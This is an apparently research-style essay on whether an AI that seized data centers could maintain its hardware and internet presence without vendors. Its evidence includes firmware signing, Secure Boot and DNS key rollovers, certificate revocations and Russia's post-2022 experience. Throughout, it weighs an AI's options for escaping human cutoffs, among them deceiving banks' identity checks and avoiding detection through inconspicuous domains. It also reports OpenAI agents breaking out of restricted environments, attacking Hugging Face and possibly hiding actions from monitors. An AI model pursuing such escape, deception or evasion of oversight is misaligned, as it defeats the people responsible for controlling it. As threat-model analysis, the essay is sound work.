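A large enough quantum computer could use a faster method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The main difficulty is that physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone, so a machine needs many of them to form each reliable "logical" qubit. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, a type of three-qubit operation, for one attempt on a 2,048-bit key. Its own calculation allows each attempt up to a 50% chance of failure, so three independent attempts would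 have at least an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

Designers can use fewer qubits if they accept more operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) describes an earlier method that needs a little over 1,000 logical qubits for a 2048-bit RSA key but 2 trillion Toffoli gates. The paper reduces the number of gates and concludes that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could find the factors in less than a week. In *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, Xue and Covey (2026) simulated a machine that splits half a million qubits among several linked modules and found that splitting them added only 16% to the running time.

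These are designs and simulations, and no publicly known quantum computer has close to half a million qubits. An AI that wanted one would have to get it built, and AI Impacts and Lee expect people to notice that sort of physical project. If it succeeded, the devices it had inherited would be easy to attack, because manufacturers can't change an RSA key fixed in a chip they have already sold, even if they use a quantum-resistant signature method in new products.

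### Leaks, flaws and lost keys

An AI might also obtain a key without calculating it. Manufacturers' signing keys have leaked through break-ins and carelessness. A leaked key works on every device that accepts it, and on some of those devices it can't be revoked.

A flaw in software that already has a valid signature can make the signing key unnecessary. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), a news article on the Secure Boot changes, gives the example of BlackLotus, malware that researchers discovered in 2023. It got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by exploiting flaws in older startup programs whose signatures were still valid. Microsoft later revoked those signatures.

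Skill therefore helps an AI find flaws, though not guess keys. The manufacturer can't repair a flaw in a device's permanent memory, so an AI that found one could rely on it for as long as the device lasted. But a flaw in one model of storage drive would probably not help with another company's GPU, and an AI couldn't be sure of finding a flaw in any given device.

A manufacturer can also lose a key. Edge (2025), in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, cites Richard Hughes, who runs a service that distributes firmware updates to Linux users. Hughes said at least one manufacturer had lost the private half of its platform key, which authorizes changes to the other Secure Boot keys on its machines. After such a loss, even a willing manufacturer can't sign anything with that key. Its existing machines keep working because they need only the public half to check signatures.

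### When an operator needs a new signature

A device that checks a file's signature offline gets the same result every time, even if the vendor no longer exists. The vendor can refuse to sign anything else, but it can't withdraw an old signature from a device it can't reach. One signed file also usually works on every device of the same model. An AI could therefore download all the available firmware for its hardware while vendors still offered it, then reinstall those files years later. It would especially need to keep the newest version, because some devices won't accept versions older than the one they last ran.

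The archive wouldn't help with a fault that nobody had fixed before the vendor left. Suppose HPE had gone out of business before anyone noticed that some of its drives fail after 32,768 hours of operation. An AI might have worked out a fix, but drives that accept only signed firmware would have rejected it.

The AI might still have kept its data by copying everything to a second set of drives before the first set reached the limit. The counter measures hours of operation, so spare drives that stay switched off don't get any closer to the limit, and the AI would have about seven and a half years instead of three years and nine months. It would have to know about the fault, though, and setting a clock forward wouldn't reveal it because the counter ignores the date. The first warning might be the failure of the oldest drives. That would be enough if the AI had installed its drives at different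 times, but it could lose everything if all the copies were on drives installed on the same day.

Signature checks can also cause problems with replacement parts. Many graphics and network cards contain a small startup program called an option ROM, and under Secure Boot the server's firmware checks its signature before running it. A new card may have a signature that an old server doesn't accept. An AI could avoid this by storing spare cards of the same age as its servers, or by updating the servers' lists of accepted certificates while the vendors still helped.

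### The independent driver that NVIDIA slowed down

Nouveau, the independent driver for NVIDIA's GPUs, shows more clearly what an operator loses without the vendor's signature. Volunteers started the project in the mid-2000s and learned how the GPUs worked largely by recording what NVIDIA's driver did, much as the Asahi developers later did with Apple's. For some older GPUs, they also wrote replacements for parts of NVIDIA's firmware.

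They could no longer do that with the second generation of NVIDIA's Maxwell GPUs, released in 2014. Several small processors inside these GPUs accept important firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it. In 2016, NVIDIA released enough signed firmware for Nouveau to draw 3D graphics, but not the firmware that manages power and clock speed. The GPUs start at a low speed, and Nouveau couldn't raise it properly without that firmware, so the driver worked but ran the GPUs at a fraction of their full speed. The next two generations, Pascal and Volta, had the same problem.

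The situation improved because NVIDIA changed its hardware and then its policy. Since the Turing generation of 2018, its GPUs have contained a larger processor whose firmware does much of the work the driver used to do, including controlling the clock speed. In 2022, when NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its driver, it also let others distribute the signed firmware for this processor. Nouveau began to use this firmware in Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, and could then run Turing and newer GPUs at much higher speeds. Older GPUs didn't benefit because they don't have this processor.

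For a decade, skilled programmers could write the driver but couldn't supply the signed firmware. Nobody calculated NVIDIA's signing key in that time, and the firmware became available because NVIDIA decided to provide it.

An AI that took over a data center would start in a much better position than Nouveau, because the servers would already have NVIDIA's driver and the signed firmware the driver uses to run the GPUs at full speed. If NVIDIA disappeared, those GPUs wouldn't slow down, but the AI couldn't fix a fault in the firmware or add a function that NVIDIA had left out.

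### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

The expiration of Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates tested what happens when a signing key goes out of use on a very large number of machines. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The hardware manufacturer usually holds the platform key at the top. Below it are key enrollment keys, some of which belong to Microsoft. Anyone who holds an enrollment key can change the firmware's list of accepted certificates and signatures and its list of revoked ones.

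| Microsoft's 2011 certificate | Expiry date in 2026 | What Microsoft signed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key enrollment certificate | June 24 | Changes to the accepted and revoked lists |
| Certificate for other companies' software | June 27 | The Linux shim, other startup programs and option ROMs |
| Certificate for Windows | October 19 | The program that starts Windows |

Microsoft promised in February that machines without the 2023 replacements would keep starting and receiving ordinary Windows updates. But they would no longer get improvements to the Windows startup program, additions to the revoked list or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) called this a "degraded security state" and warned that newer operating systems, firmware or hardware might eventually fail to load. Microsoft also warned that the change might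 affect BitLocker, its disk encryption, which can rely on Secure Boot.

The machines keep starting because their firmware isn't supposed to check the dates. Steve (2026), a member of the Debian Linux team responsible for this part of startup, explains in *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* that under the Secure Boot specification, firmware should check only the signatures, so existing software should keep starting unless the firmware has a bug.

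Commenters on Edge's article explained why firmware doesn't enforce the expiry dates. Firmware has no reliable source of time when a machine starts, and an attacker with administrative control could set the clock back. The certificate format requires an expiry date, so the developers of a widely used firmware package switched off the date check. One commenter said enforcing the dates would be "a total disaster" because graphics cards, network cards and storage controllers would all stop starting up on June 27, 2026.

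### What happened after June

On July 14, almost three weeks after the first expiry, Microsoft repeated that machines without the new certificates would continue to start, and promised to keep installing the replacements for several months. But according to Windows Latest, a machine with only the old enrollment certificate could no longer block newly discovered malware like BlackLotus.

The next day, engineers from Microsoft and about a dozen hardware brands spent 12 hours answering administrators' questions online. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) describes administrators struggling with failed updates and machines that repeatedly prompted for a disk recovery key. These problems came from installing the new certificates, not from keeping the old ones.

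One administrator was responsible for about 3,700 Dell and Lenovo machines. Microsoft's management service had failed to configure about 500 of them. Of the roughly 2,800 machines his team had processed, about 30, or 1.1%, needed their BitLocker recovery keys. Microsoft said this wasn't an expected part of the update and blamed unusual settings or faults in particular firmware. The administrator's organization had stored the keys in three places, so his three-person team lost only time. An AI would also need to keep backup keys somewhere other than on the machines they unlock.

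An update that appeared to succeed can also prevent a machine from starting much later. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes a machine that has switched to a startup program signed with the 2023 certificate. If someone then resets the firmware to factory settings that don't include that certificate, Secure Boot blocks the program. To recover, someone has to start the machine from a USB drive that restores the certificate. Many servers have remote management controls that can imitate a USB drive, but an AI without them would need a robot or a person to plug one in.

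Linux distributors had a different problem, because some new machines accept only the 2023 certificates and reject older shims. Steve blames Microsoft for starting late. A common rule of thumb is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which for this one was around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but didn't sign shims with them until October 2025, about eight months before the old certificate expired.

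During those months, Microsoft returned two copies of each approved shim, one signed with each key. A distributor could put both signatures on a single copy that would start on the vast majority of machines, old or new, and Steve planned to do this for Debian. He was surprised that few other distributors had applied, and urged them to hurry because Microsoft could sign with both keys only until the old certificate expired. An AI that kept one of these shims could use it on old and new machines for as long as the machines lasted. If it later changed the shim, it would need a new signature.

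Some machines may never get the 2023 certificates. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell left out devices whose service life had ended before January 1, 2026. HP couldn't supply the new firmware for business PCs released in 2018 or earlier, and Lenovo left out some products it no longer supported. Microsoft (2026) told owners of machines like these that Secure Boot would still protect them against known threats. The machines kept running without the new certificates, although their manufacturers had in effect stopped supporting them.

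This evidence is limited because Microsoft had an interest in reassuring its customers and the administrators' reports cover only the first three weeks. The certificate for the Windows startup program also had the latest expiry date, October 19, but firmware that ignores the expiry date on one certificate is unlikely to enforce it on another.

### Machines whose owners can replace the keys

An AI in an owner's position could avoid most of these problems, because many servers let their owners switch Secure Boot off or install their own keys. Two commenters on Edge's article had created keys for their own Linux machines or knew of people who had. Others said the practice was rare, mainly because the owner first has to put the firmware into a special setup mode. An AI with its own keys could sign a new kernel at any time. It would probably leave Microsoft's certificates on the accepted list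 so that existing graphics and network cards could still start.

Switching Secure Boot off would be simpler but would remove a defense against malware. The loss would matter most while people were trying to break into the AI's machines, and far less if nobody were left to attack them.

The owner has no such choice with a GPU or a drive whose manufacturer fixed the key in the chip. The signature requirement limits what the AI can change, but the device can still run firmware that the vendor has already signed. This dependence is weaker than a skeptic's argument requires, because an AI that only wanted to keep its existing computers running could leave most of their firmware alone for years.

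Being unable to change firmware would keep the AI from running its machines only if a fault stopped a device it needed, no signed version corrected the fault, and the AI couldn't work around it. The fault would stop the AI altogether only if it affected most of the machines before the AI could replace them. The HPE drives came close to meeting these conditions, since they would have failed on a schedule if nobody had found the error in time. Other devices may contain similar undiscovered errors. An AI could reduce the danger by using drives and GPUs from several manufacturers, which are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

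## Public certificates, domain names and hosted services

Public certificates and domain names expire unless outside parties renew them. By contrast, a drive will accept firmware that its manufacturer signed years ago, even if the manufacturer no longer exists. Certificates and domain names are also useful only because other people's computers recognize them, and an AI with full control of its own machines couldn't create that recognition itself.

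### Who decides which certificates strangers accept

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keep the most important trust lists, and each can remove an authority from its list. In 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, citing repeated failures to follow the rules. Entrust sold its public certificate business within a year.

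The four software companies and the public certificate authorities agree on common rules through a voluntary association, the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records an April 2025 vote to shorten the lifetimes of public certificates in stages. Apple proposed the change. All four companies and 25 authorities voted for it, and 5 authorities abstained. A proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and half of the companies' votes plus one, so any two of the four companies could have blocked it.

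According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limits depend on when an authority issues the certificate. The last column is a year divided by the longest lifetime.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

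A single browser maker can also shorten certificate lifetimes faster than the agreed schedule. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's certificate service will cut lifetimes to 90 days at the end of 2026 because of a Google Chrome policy, according to the university's staff guidance, *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025).

A certificate is accurate when an authority issues it, but the domain may later change hands, or someone may steal the private key. The authority can then revoke the certificate. According to the CA/Browser Forum, revocation doesn't protect users well enough, because the services that report it can be slow or inaccurate and authorities don't always revoke bad certificates on time. Browsers enforce expiry dates much more reliably. Refusing to renew an AI's certificate would therefore be a more reliable way to cut it off than revoking the certificate it already had.

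### Renewal without a person

Replacing hundreds of certificates by hand eight times a year would take a lot of work, so most operators will need to automate it. The usual method is a protocol called ACME:

1. The server generates its keys and asks an authority for a certificate for a domain.
2. The authority sends back a random value.
3. The server publishes that value at a set address on its website or in the domain's public records.
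4. The authority looks for the value, usually from several places on the internet.
5. If the value is there, the authority signs the certificate and the server installs it.

Getting a certificate by proving control of a domain normally takes a few minutes at most, and nobody has to approve it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, issues certificates this way for free. The check doesn't establish who the applicant is, so an AI could pass it as easily as a company could. Some certificates also name an organization, which the authority must verify separately, but browsers accept certificates that don't.

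More frequent renewals give an operator more chances to miss one. If an operator has 100 public certificates and misses each renewal with an independent probability of 0.1% (again an invented figure), the chance of missing at least one in a year is about 9% with 398-day certificates and about 54% with 47-day certificates. A renewal program reduces this risk because it can retry. If it first tries to renew a 47-day certificate after two-thirds of the lifetime has passed, it has about 16 days left to retry, so a brief network fault would hardly matter. A mistake in the domain's settings could defeat every attempt, but an AI that watched for failed renewals would have two weeks to find it.

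Maintaining public certificates is among the easiest upkeep tasks for an AI, as long as certificate authorities serve everyone. It also depends on keeping the domain name.

### Renting a name

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that computers use. To find a website ending in .com, a program called a resolver first queries a root server to locate the .com servers, then queries one of those to learn which server holds the website's records, and gets the numeric address from that server.

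According to the *FAQs* of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, a customer registers a name by signing a contract with a registrar and supplying contact details and technical information. The registrar passes the technical information to the registry, the organization that runs the directory for a particular ending, such as .com. ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) makes an American company, Verisign, the only registry for .com.

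Registrars sell domain names by the year, with at most ten years remaining at any time, so nobody can buy one permanently. Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, reports that Verisign's wholesale price for a .com name would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on November 1, 2026. Ten years at the new price would cost about $110, plus the registrar's markup. A registrar can charge a stored payment card automatically for each renewal, so an AI would have little to do after registering the name.

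Paying for ten years doesn't guarantee ten years of use, because several parties can take the name away sooner:

- **The registrar** must verify the customer's contact details. According to NameSilo, itself a registrar, it can suspend the name of a customer who doesn't respond to a verification email.
- **The registry** can block a renewal or remove the name from its directory, for instance under a court order.
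- **A court or dispute panel** can award the name to someone else, usually the owner of a trademark.

ICANN can also suspend a registrar, but this is less of a threat to customers because another registrar can take over their names. Verisign has to arrange for a copy of its .com data that would let a successor run the directory. These arrangements protect customers when one company fails, but only if another company can replace it.

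Country endings such as .uk have their own registries and rules, so an AI could spread its names across several countries to keep one registry's refusal from affecting them all. But ICANN warns that an armed conflict could affect names under a country's ending if it stopped the registry there from operating.

### The people who sign the root

An attacker who forged a DNS answer could send a visitor to the wrong server. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, lets a resolver detect forgeries by checking signatures. Each level of DNS authenticates the keys of the level below, much as certificate authorities do. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls the key at the top, the root key signing key, the system's "single trust anchor".

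ICANN keeps this key in hardware security modules, locked in safes at two guarded sites in the United States, one of them in El Segundo, California. About four times a year, people with separate roles meet at one of the sites for a scheduled ceremony, which the public can watch online. No one can use the key alone. Participants open the safes and use the root key to approve the working keys that Verisign will use to sign the root directory during the next quarter, so DNSSEC depends on people physically opening a safe every few months. The COVID-19 pandemic forced participants to attend remotely for a time, according to ICANN, but someone still had to open the safes.

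ICANN replaced the DNS root key in October 2026, for only the second time since it began signing the root in 2010. According to *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, IANA generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it. It generated another in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. ICANN says a move to new security modules required this later key. Resolvers that update automatically start trusting a new key once it has appeared for 30 days under the old key's signature. Before the change, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

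The new key began signing on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was investigating reports that the change had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and remove it on March 22. It intends to change the key about every three years from now on.

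A connected machine normally needs no help with a key change. But a spare server set up in 2023 and first switched on in November 2026 would not recognize the new key, so its administrator would have to install it. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expected most people not to notice, unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. An AI that maintained its own resolvers would need to make sure they had the current keys, perhaps by using IANA's free tool to fetch and verify them.

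The ceremonies matter less to an AI's own network. The resolver checks the signatures, so whoever administers it can turn the check off or configure it to trust a different key. ICANN also can't easily withhold root signatures from one user without withholding them from everyone, because everyone downloads the same public data.

### Accounts on other people's machines

The provider of a hosted service does the work itself. A cloud company runs the machines, a bank moves the money, and a code-hosting site stores the files. An internet connection is also a hosted service, and its provider usually assigns the customer's IP addresses.

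Once a cloud account is open, programs can do most of the routine work, such as renting a server, copying software onto it, paying the bill and shutting it down. Opening the account can be harder. A cloud provider may ask for a payment card and a telephone number, and its staff may review a large order for GPUs. Banks generally have to verify who their customers are, often with government identity documents and sometimes with a live video check. An AI has no such documents, so it would need a person or a company to hold the account, or it would have to deceive the bank. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found that AI models can do many of the separate steps in copying themselves to rented computers, but they struggled with identity checks in its 2025 tests.

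An AI that took over a company's systems would inherit accounts whose owners had already passed these checks. It could lose that advantage later, because banks and cloud providers can ask for new documents when an account's activity changes. A sudden increase in spending on servers might prompt such a request.

Vendors also run servers that verify licenses or hardware. Virtuozzo uses one to confirm that the license for its cluster software is active. NVIDIA runs one that checks signed reports from its GPUs to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its firmware unaltered. An AI wouldn't need that confirmation to use its own GPUs, but it could lose business without it, because a customer might insist on it before sending confidential data.

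### OpenAI cuts off its own models

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on October 1.

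OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided about each remaining type of work separately.

In both cases, OpenAI controlled the machines, so it could simply stop the models from using tools, without waiting for a certificate to expire or asking a vendor to withdraw a license. A developer can cut off an AI this way much faster and more completely than a certificate authority or registrar could. Doing so also hurts the developer. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, and the September pause lasted only 11 days.

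During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access for training. According to The Tribune, OpenAI also reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

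Evidence from outside OpenAI is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

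The pause worked because the models were running on OpenAI's machines. If one had copied itself to a server elsewhere, OpenAI could not have paused that copy. It would have needed the server's owner, a cloud provider or an internet provider to find the copy and act.

### What an AI loses when providers refuse

The losses from refusal vary greatly, and some of these services would still matter if every provider had disappeared.

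| Dependency | Main loss if providers refuse | Remaining need if no people are left |
|---|---|---|
| Public certificate | Visitors whose browsers trust its website | None, once its own machines use private certificates |
| Domain name | A public address for its website and email | None, once its own machines use internal names |
| Root signatures | Protection against forged DNS answers | None on an isolated network |
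| Cloud account | The rented machines | Control of those machines, if it still runs on them |
| Payment account | Power, parts and labor that it would buy | None, since there is nobody to pay |
| Vendor's license server | The licensed product, unless it can alter the check | The same |

Losing public certificates would do the least damage to most AIs. A computer that connects to someone else's website doesn't usually need a public certificate, because only the website has to prove its identity. An AI that earned money by logging in to its customers' systems could keep working without one.

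If the AI ran a public website and its certificate expired, browsers would show visitors a prominent warning. The AI could switch the site to an unencrypted connection, which browsers warn about less conspicuously. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, which worried that some ordinary websites would do this if they failed to automate renewal. But anyone on the network between the site and its visitors could then read or change the traffic, so the AI would probably lose customers who had to enter a password or a card number.

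Losing a domain name would be worse because other accounts often depend on it. Email to that domain would stop arriving, including password reset messages from the bank or the cloud provider. The server also couldn't pass the check for a new certificate in that name. The AI could avoid some of this damage by using email addresses at several unrelated domains.

Without a way to pay, an AI would have trouble getting anything it couldn't make itself, including electricity and spare parts. It might hold cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account, but sellers would have to accept it. An AI that rented its computers from a cloud provider would lose them immediately if it lost its account. Being refused payment services or cloud hosting would therefore affect the physical upkeep that skeptics usually have in mind as much as the non-physical kind.

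If one certificate authority refused to serve the AI, the AI could buy the same certificate from dozens of others. Its opponents would find it easier to organize a refusal by the few browser makers who could make nearly all browsers reject a particular certificate, or by Verisign, which could remove any .com name. But these companies would have to know which certificates and names belonged to the AI, and the automated check for issuing a certificate only tests control of the domain. Karnofsky's account of recruitment suggests that human allies might also apply on the AI's behalf.

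Shorter certificate lifetimes help the AI's opponents because they leave it less time to find a substitute after a certificate authority refuses to issue a new one. A certificate issued today can last up to 200 days, but one issued from March 2029 will last at most 47. Authorities already have to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some cases, such as the theft of its private key, so an AI that relied on public certificates would need a plan for losing one within a day.

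### What remains when nobody is left

If everyone died, some of these services would keep running for a while. A certificate authority's computers might continue to issue certificates, and a registrar's might continue to charge stored cards. But even if every machine kept working, the root signatures would expire within months because nobody would hold the next signing ceremony. Resolvers that still checked the signatures would then stop returning answers.

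An AI that only had to connect its own machines would not need any of this, but it would have to find where those machines still relied on it. The CA/Browser Forum writes its rules on certificate lifetimes for servers on the public internet, and acknowledges that people use the same kind of certificate for other purposes. For example, a company might put a public certificate on an internal storage server because its staff found that easier than distributing a private root. That certificate would expire with the others, and the AI's own machines would refuse to connect to the storage server.

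The AI could replace such a certificate with a private one if it knew the certificate existed. Encryption Consulting, which sells help with certificates, advises companies to make a complete inventory before they automate renewal. An AI could check its inventory by disconnecting a spare cluster from the internet for 200 days, the longest that a public certificate issued today can last. With 47-day certificates, the test would take less than seven weeks. Programs that download files from a public address whenever they start would also fail the test. The AI could keep copies of those files and set its internal DNS to direct the programs to the copies.

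Licensed products that contact the vendor would be harder to fix. The vendor's server would eventually stop responding, but the code that waits for its answer would still be on the AI's machines. The AI would have to alter that code or replace the product.

A tenant could lose its account even after the provider's staff had died. If the payment card expired, an automated billing system might suspend the account and shut down the rented machines, and nobody would be there to hear an appeal.

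## What Russia lost and kept after vendors left in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western companies stopped supplying Russian customers with certificates, software licenses, updates and online services. Russian banks, telephone companies and factories still controlled their own machines but had to keep them working without those suppliers. An AI whose suppliers refused to serve it would be in a similar position, although Russia had several advantages that such an AI might lack.

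### A certificate authority that few browsers accepted

Sanctions stopped Western certificate authorities from accepting payments from Russian websites, so the websites couldn't renew their certificates, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*. EFF, an American digital rights group, says certificate authorities also refused orders for .ru domains and revoked certificates that Russian banks already had.

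In March 2022, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development created its own certificate authority, with a root certificate valid for ten years. It offered organizations free certificates within five working days, and Sberbank, VTB and the central bank were among the first to get them. Like any private authority, it had difficulty getting other people's machines to trust it. Only Yandex Browser and Atom, both Russian, accepted the new root. Users of other browsers had to switch or install the root themselves. In *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, one participant wrote that the ministry's system immediately failed the technical requirements for inclusion.

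Apart from sanctions, browser makers had a security reason to refuse the ministry's root. A browser that trusts a root normally accepts that root's certificates for any domain. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) points out that the ministry's root could therefore certify a fake Gmail site as well as a bank's site, and that government filtering equipment is already installed on Russian internet providers' networks. With both, the state could read encrypted traffic without triggering a browser warning. When Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a similar root in 2019, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it.

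Yandex tried to answer this worry by claiming that its browser would accept the state's certificates only for domains on an approved list (Böck, 2022, *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*). That limit wouldn't protect someone who had installed the root in another browser. An AI that asked the public to trust its own root would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form.

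For four years, few websites used the state's certificates because they could still get foreign ones. The banks moved to GlobalSign, a Japanese authority. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) examined about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates on June 15, 2026. Let's Encrypt had issued about 74% of the certificates and GlobalSign 13.4%, while the state authority covered 17 websites.

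### Four authorities in eight weeks

GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian organizations in mid-June 2026. CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026) attributes this to CA/Browser Forum rules that took effect in early May and barred certificate authorities from issuing certificates to organizations on sanctions lists.

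The affected banks soon switched to HARICA, a Greek academic authority. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, arguing that the certificates identified only a domain and that it wasn't competent to decide whether a domain's owner was under sanctions. By July 27, a Greek supervisory body appeared to have confirmed that HARICA had revoked them. The banks then moved to TrustAsia, in China. Seven major banks were still using TrustAsia's certificates on July 31, but by August 3 they had switched at least some of their websites to the state authority.

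| Authority | Country | When the banks relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalSign | Japan | 2022 to June 2026 |
| HARICA | Greece | June to July 2026 |
| TrustAsia | China | Late July 2026 |
| State authority | Russia | From early August 2026 |

An operator refused by one certificate authority can find another within days, but in this case each replacement lasted less time than the one before. The authorities also revoked certificates before they expired. Rucenter, a Russian registrar, said that HARICA did so too quickly for some website owners to react. An AI that expected its certificates to keep working for months after a refusal might also have too little time to react.

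TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) reports that GlobalSign's first wave of revocations affected 15,000 to 20,000 domains and its second affected 310 domains at 44 companies. By November, Rucenter had counted about 11,000 revoked certificates at 1,300 organizations, including 4,800 from GlobalSign and 3,400 from HARICA. The domain and certificate counts don't necessarily conflict, because one certificate can cover many domains.

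The revocations mainly hit organizations that were easy to identify, such as a large bank that is on a public sanctions list and has a well-known domain name. Even so, Mediazona found that T-Bank's main website still had a Let's Encrypt certificate in August, when the bank had moved only an older address to the state authority. An AI using an unremarkable domain would be harder to find than a bank.

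### Recognition inside Russia and outside it

The revocations gave the state authority many more customers. Kommersant's *Ключ к доверию* reports that the authority had 14,100 active certificates after the summer. IPinfo's count of 17 websites isn't directly comparable, since it came from a sample of .ru domains, but the increase was clearly large.

Not all browsers accepted the state's certificates. After VTB and Alfa-Bank switched to them, most foreign browsers had trouble opening the banks' websites or couldn't open them at all, according to CNews. In October, Russia's banking association asked the government to require makers of computers and phones to install the certificates before sale. Experts thought that probably only manufacturers that prepared special firmware for Russia would comply.

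Yandex Browser let a large audience reach the banks without installing anything. Yandex claims 100 million users in Russia in Kommersant's *Агенты безопасности соединений* (2026). But its browser had only about 10% of the market in Belarus and 5 to 6% in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so it helped Russian companies much less abroad. On November 20, the Italian authority Actalis revoked certificates for almost two dozen domains of Sberbank's Belarusian branch. A Korean authority issued the branch a replacement the same day, but that certificate soon appeared as revoked too.

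A company can avoid the browser by giving customers its own app, because an app can carry a separate trust list. Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026), in *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found the state's certificates in 399 of them, or 28.6%. Among the 100 most popular apps, those with the certificates accounted for 81.4% of downloads. Many of the apps stored the certificate files under identical names and paths, so developers probably copied them with shared software rather than adding them one by one.

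The study examined the apps' files without running them. Some apps may never use the state's certificates, so the study doesn't show how many would accept one. It does suggest that an organization with popular software can get a new root certificate onto millions of phones without Google's approval and without most users noticing.

Apple keeps tighter control over what people install on its phones. In 2022 it closed the developer accounts of several sanctioned banks and removed their apps worldwide. Mediazona describes how the banks returned under individual developers' names, with apps disguised as coupon trackers, games or gift advisors, and urged customers to install them before Apple noticed. Each app lasted only until Apple found it, so the banks could release new ones but couldn't keep a lasting presence in the store.

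Russia plans to issue certificates for signing software as well as for websites. Vedomosti's *Российские разработчики получат национальные сертификаты для подписи кода* (2026) reports that the rules should take effect in March 2027, but that Microsoft, Apple and Google don't recognize the state authority. Experts expect the certificates to replace Western ones mainly inside Russia. A certificate could confirm who wrote a program, but it wouldn't get a sanctioned developer back into Apple's or Google's app store.

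### Mobile networks without their suppliers

Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia had supplied close to half of Russia's mobile base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. Both planned to leave Russia by the end of 2022 and stop providing software updates. For *Russian mobile calls, internet seen deteriorating after Nokia, Ericsson leave*, Mukherjee and Marrow (2022) asked industry sources, including five senior executives, what would happen next.

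The sources expected slower connections, more dropped calls and longer outages. They considered missing software the biggest problem, because operators could stockpile spare parts but relied on regular licensed updates to keep a network's parts working together. They thought rural networks would fail first as operators moved equipment to the cities. Leonid Konik, who runs a Russian IT publication, said that if the situation lasted for years, coverage might shrink to large cities and rich suburbs, as in the late 1990s. Russia's digital ministry said the vendors' departure would not affect quality.

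Early measurements partly supported both sides. Telecom Daily, a Russian industry publication, used tens of thousands of speed tests to compare February 2023 with a year earlier. It found that average mobile speeds had risen by 32% in Moscow and fallen by 7% in other regions, according to the Romanian technology site itmania.ro. This pattern resembles the predicted retreat to the cities. Telecom Daily blamed a shortage of equipment and operators' preference for putting new base stations in larger cities, but it also attributed part of Moscow's increase to a fall in traffic there.

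The operators disputed the result. Megafon reported that its average speed had risen by 18.5% in Moscow and 14% elsewhere, and MTS said it had seen no decline. Both companies had an interest in reporting good service, but their claims don't directly contradict the result, because their own networks could have improved while the average across all operators fell.

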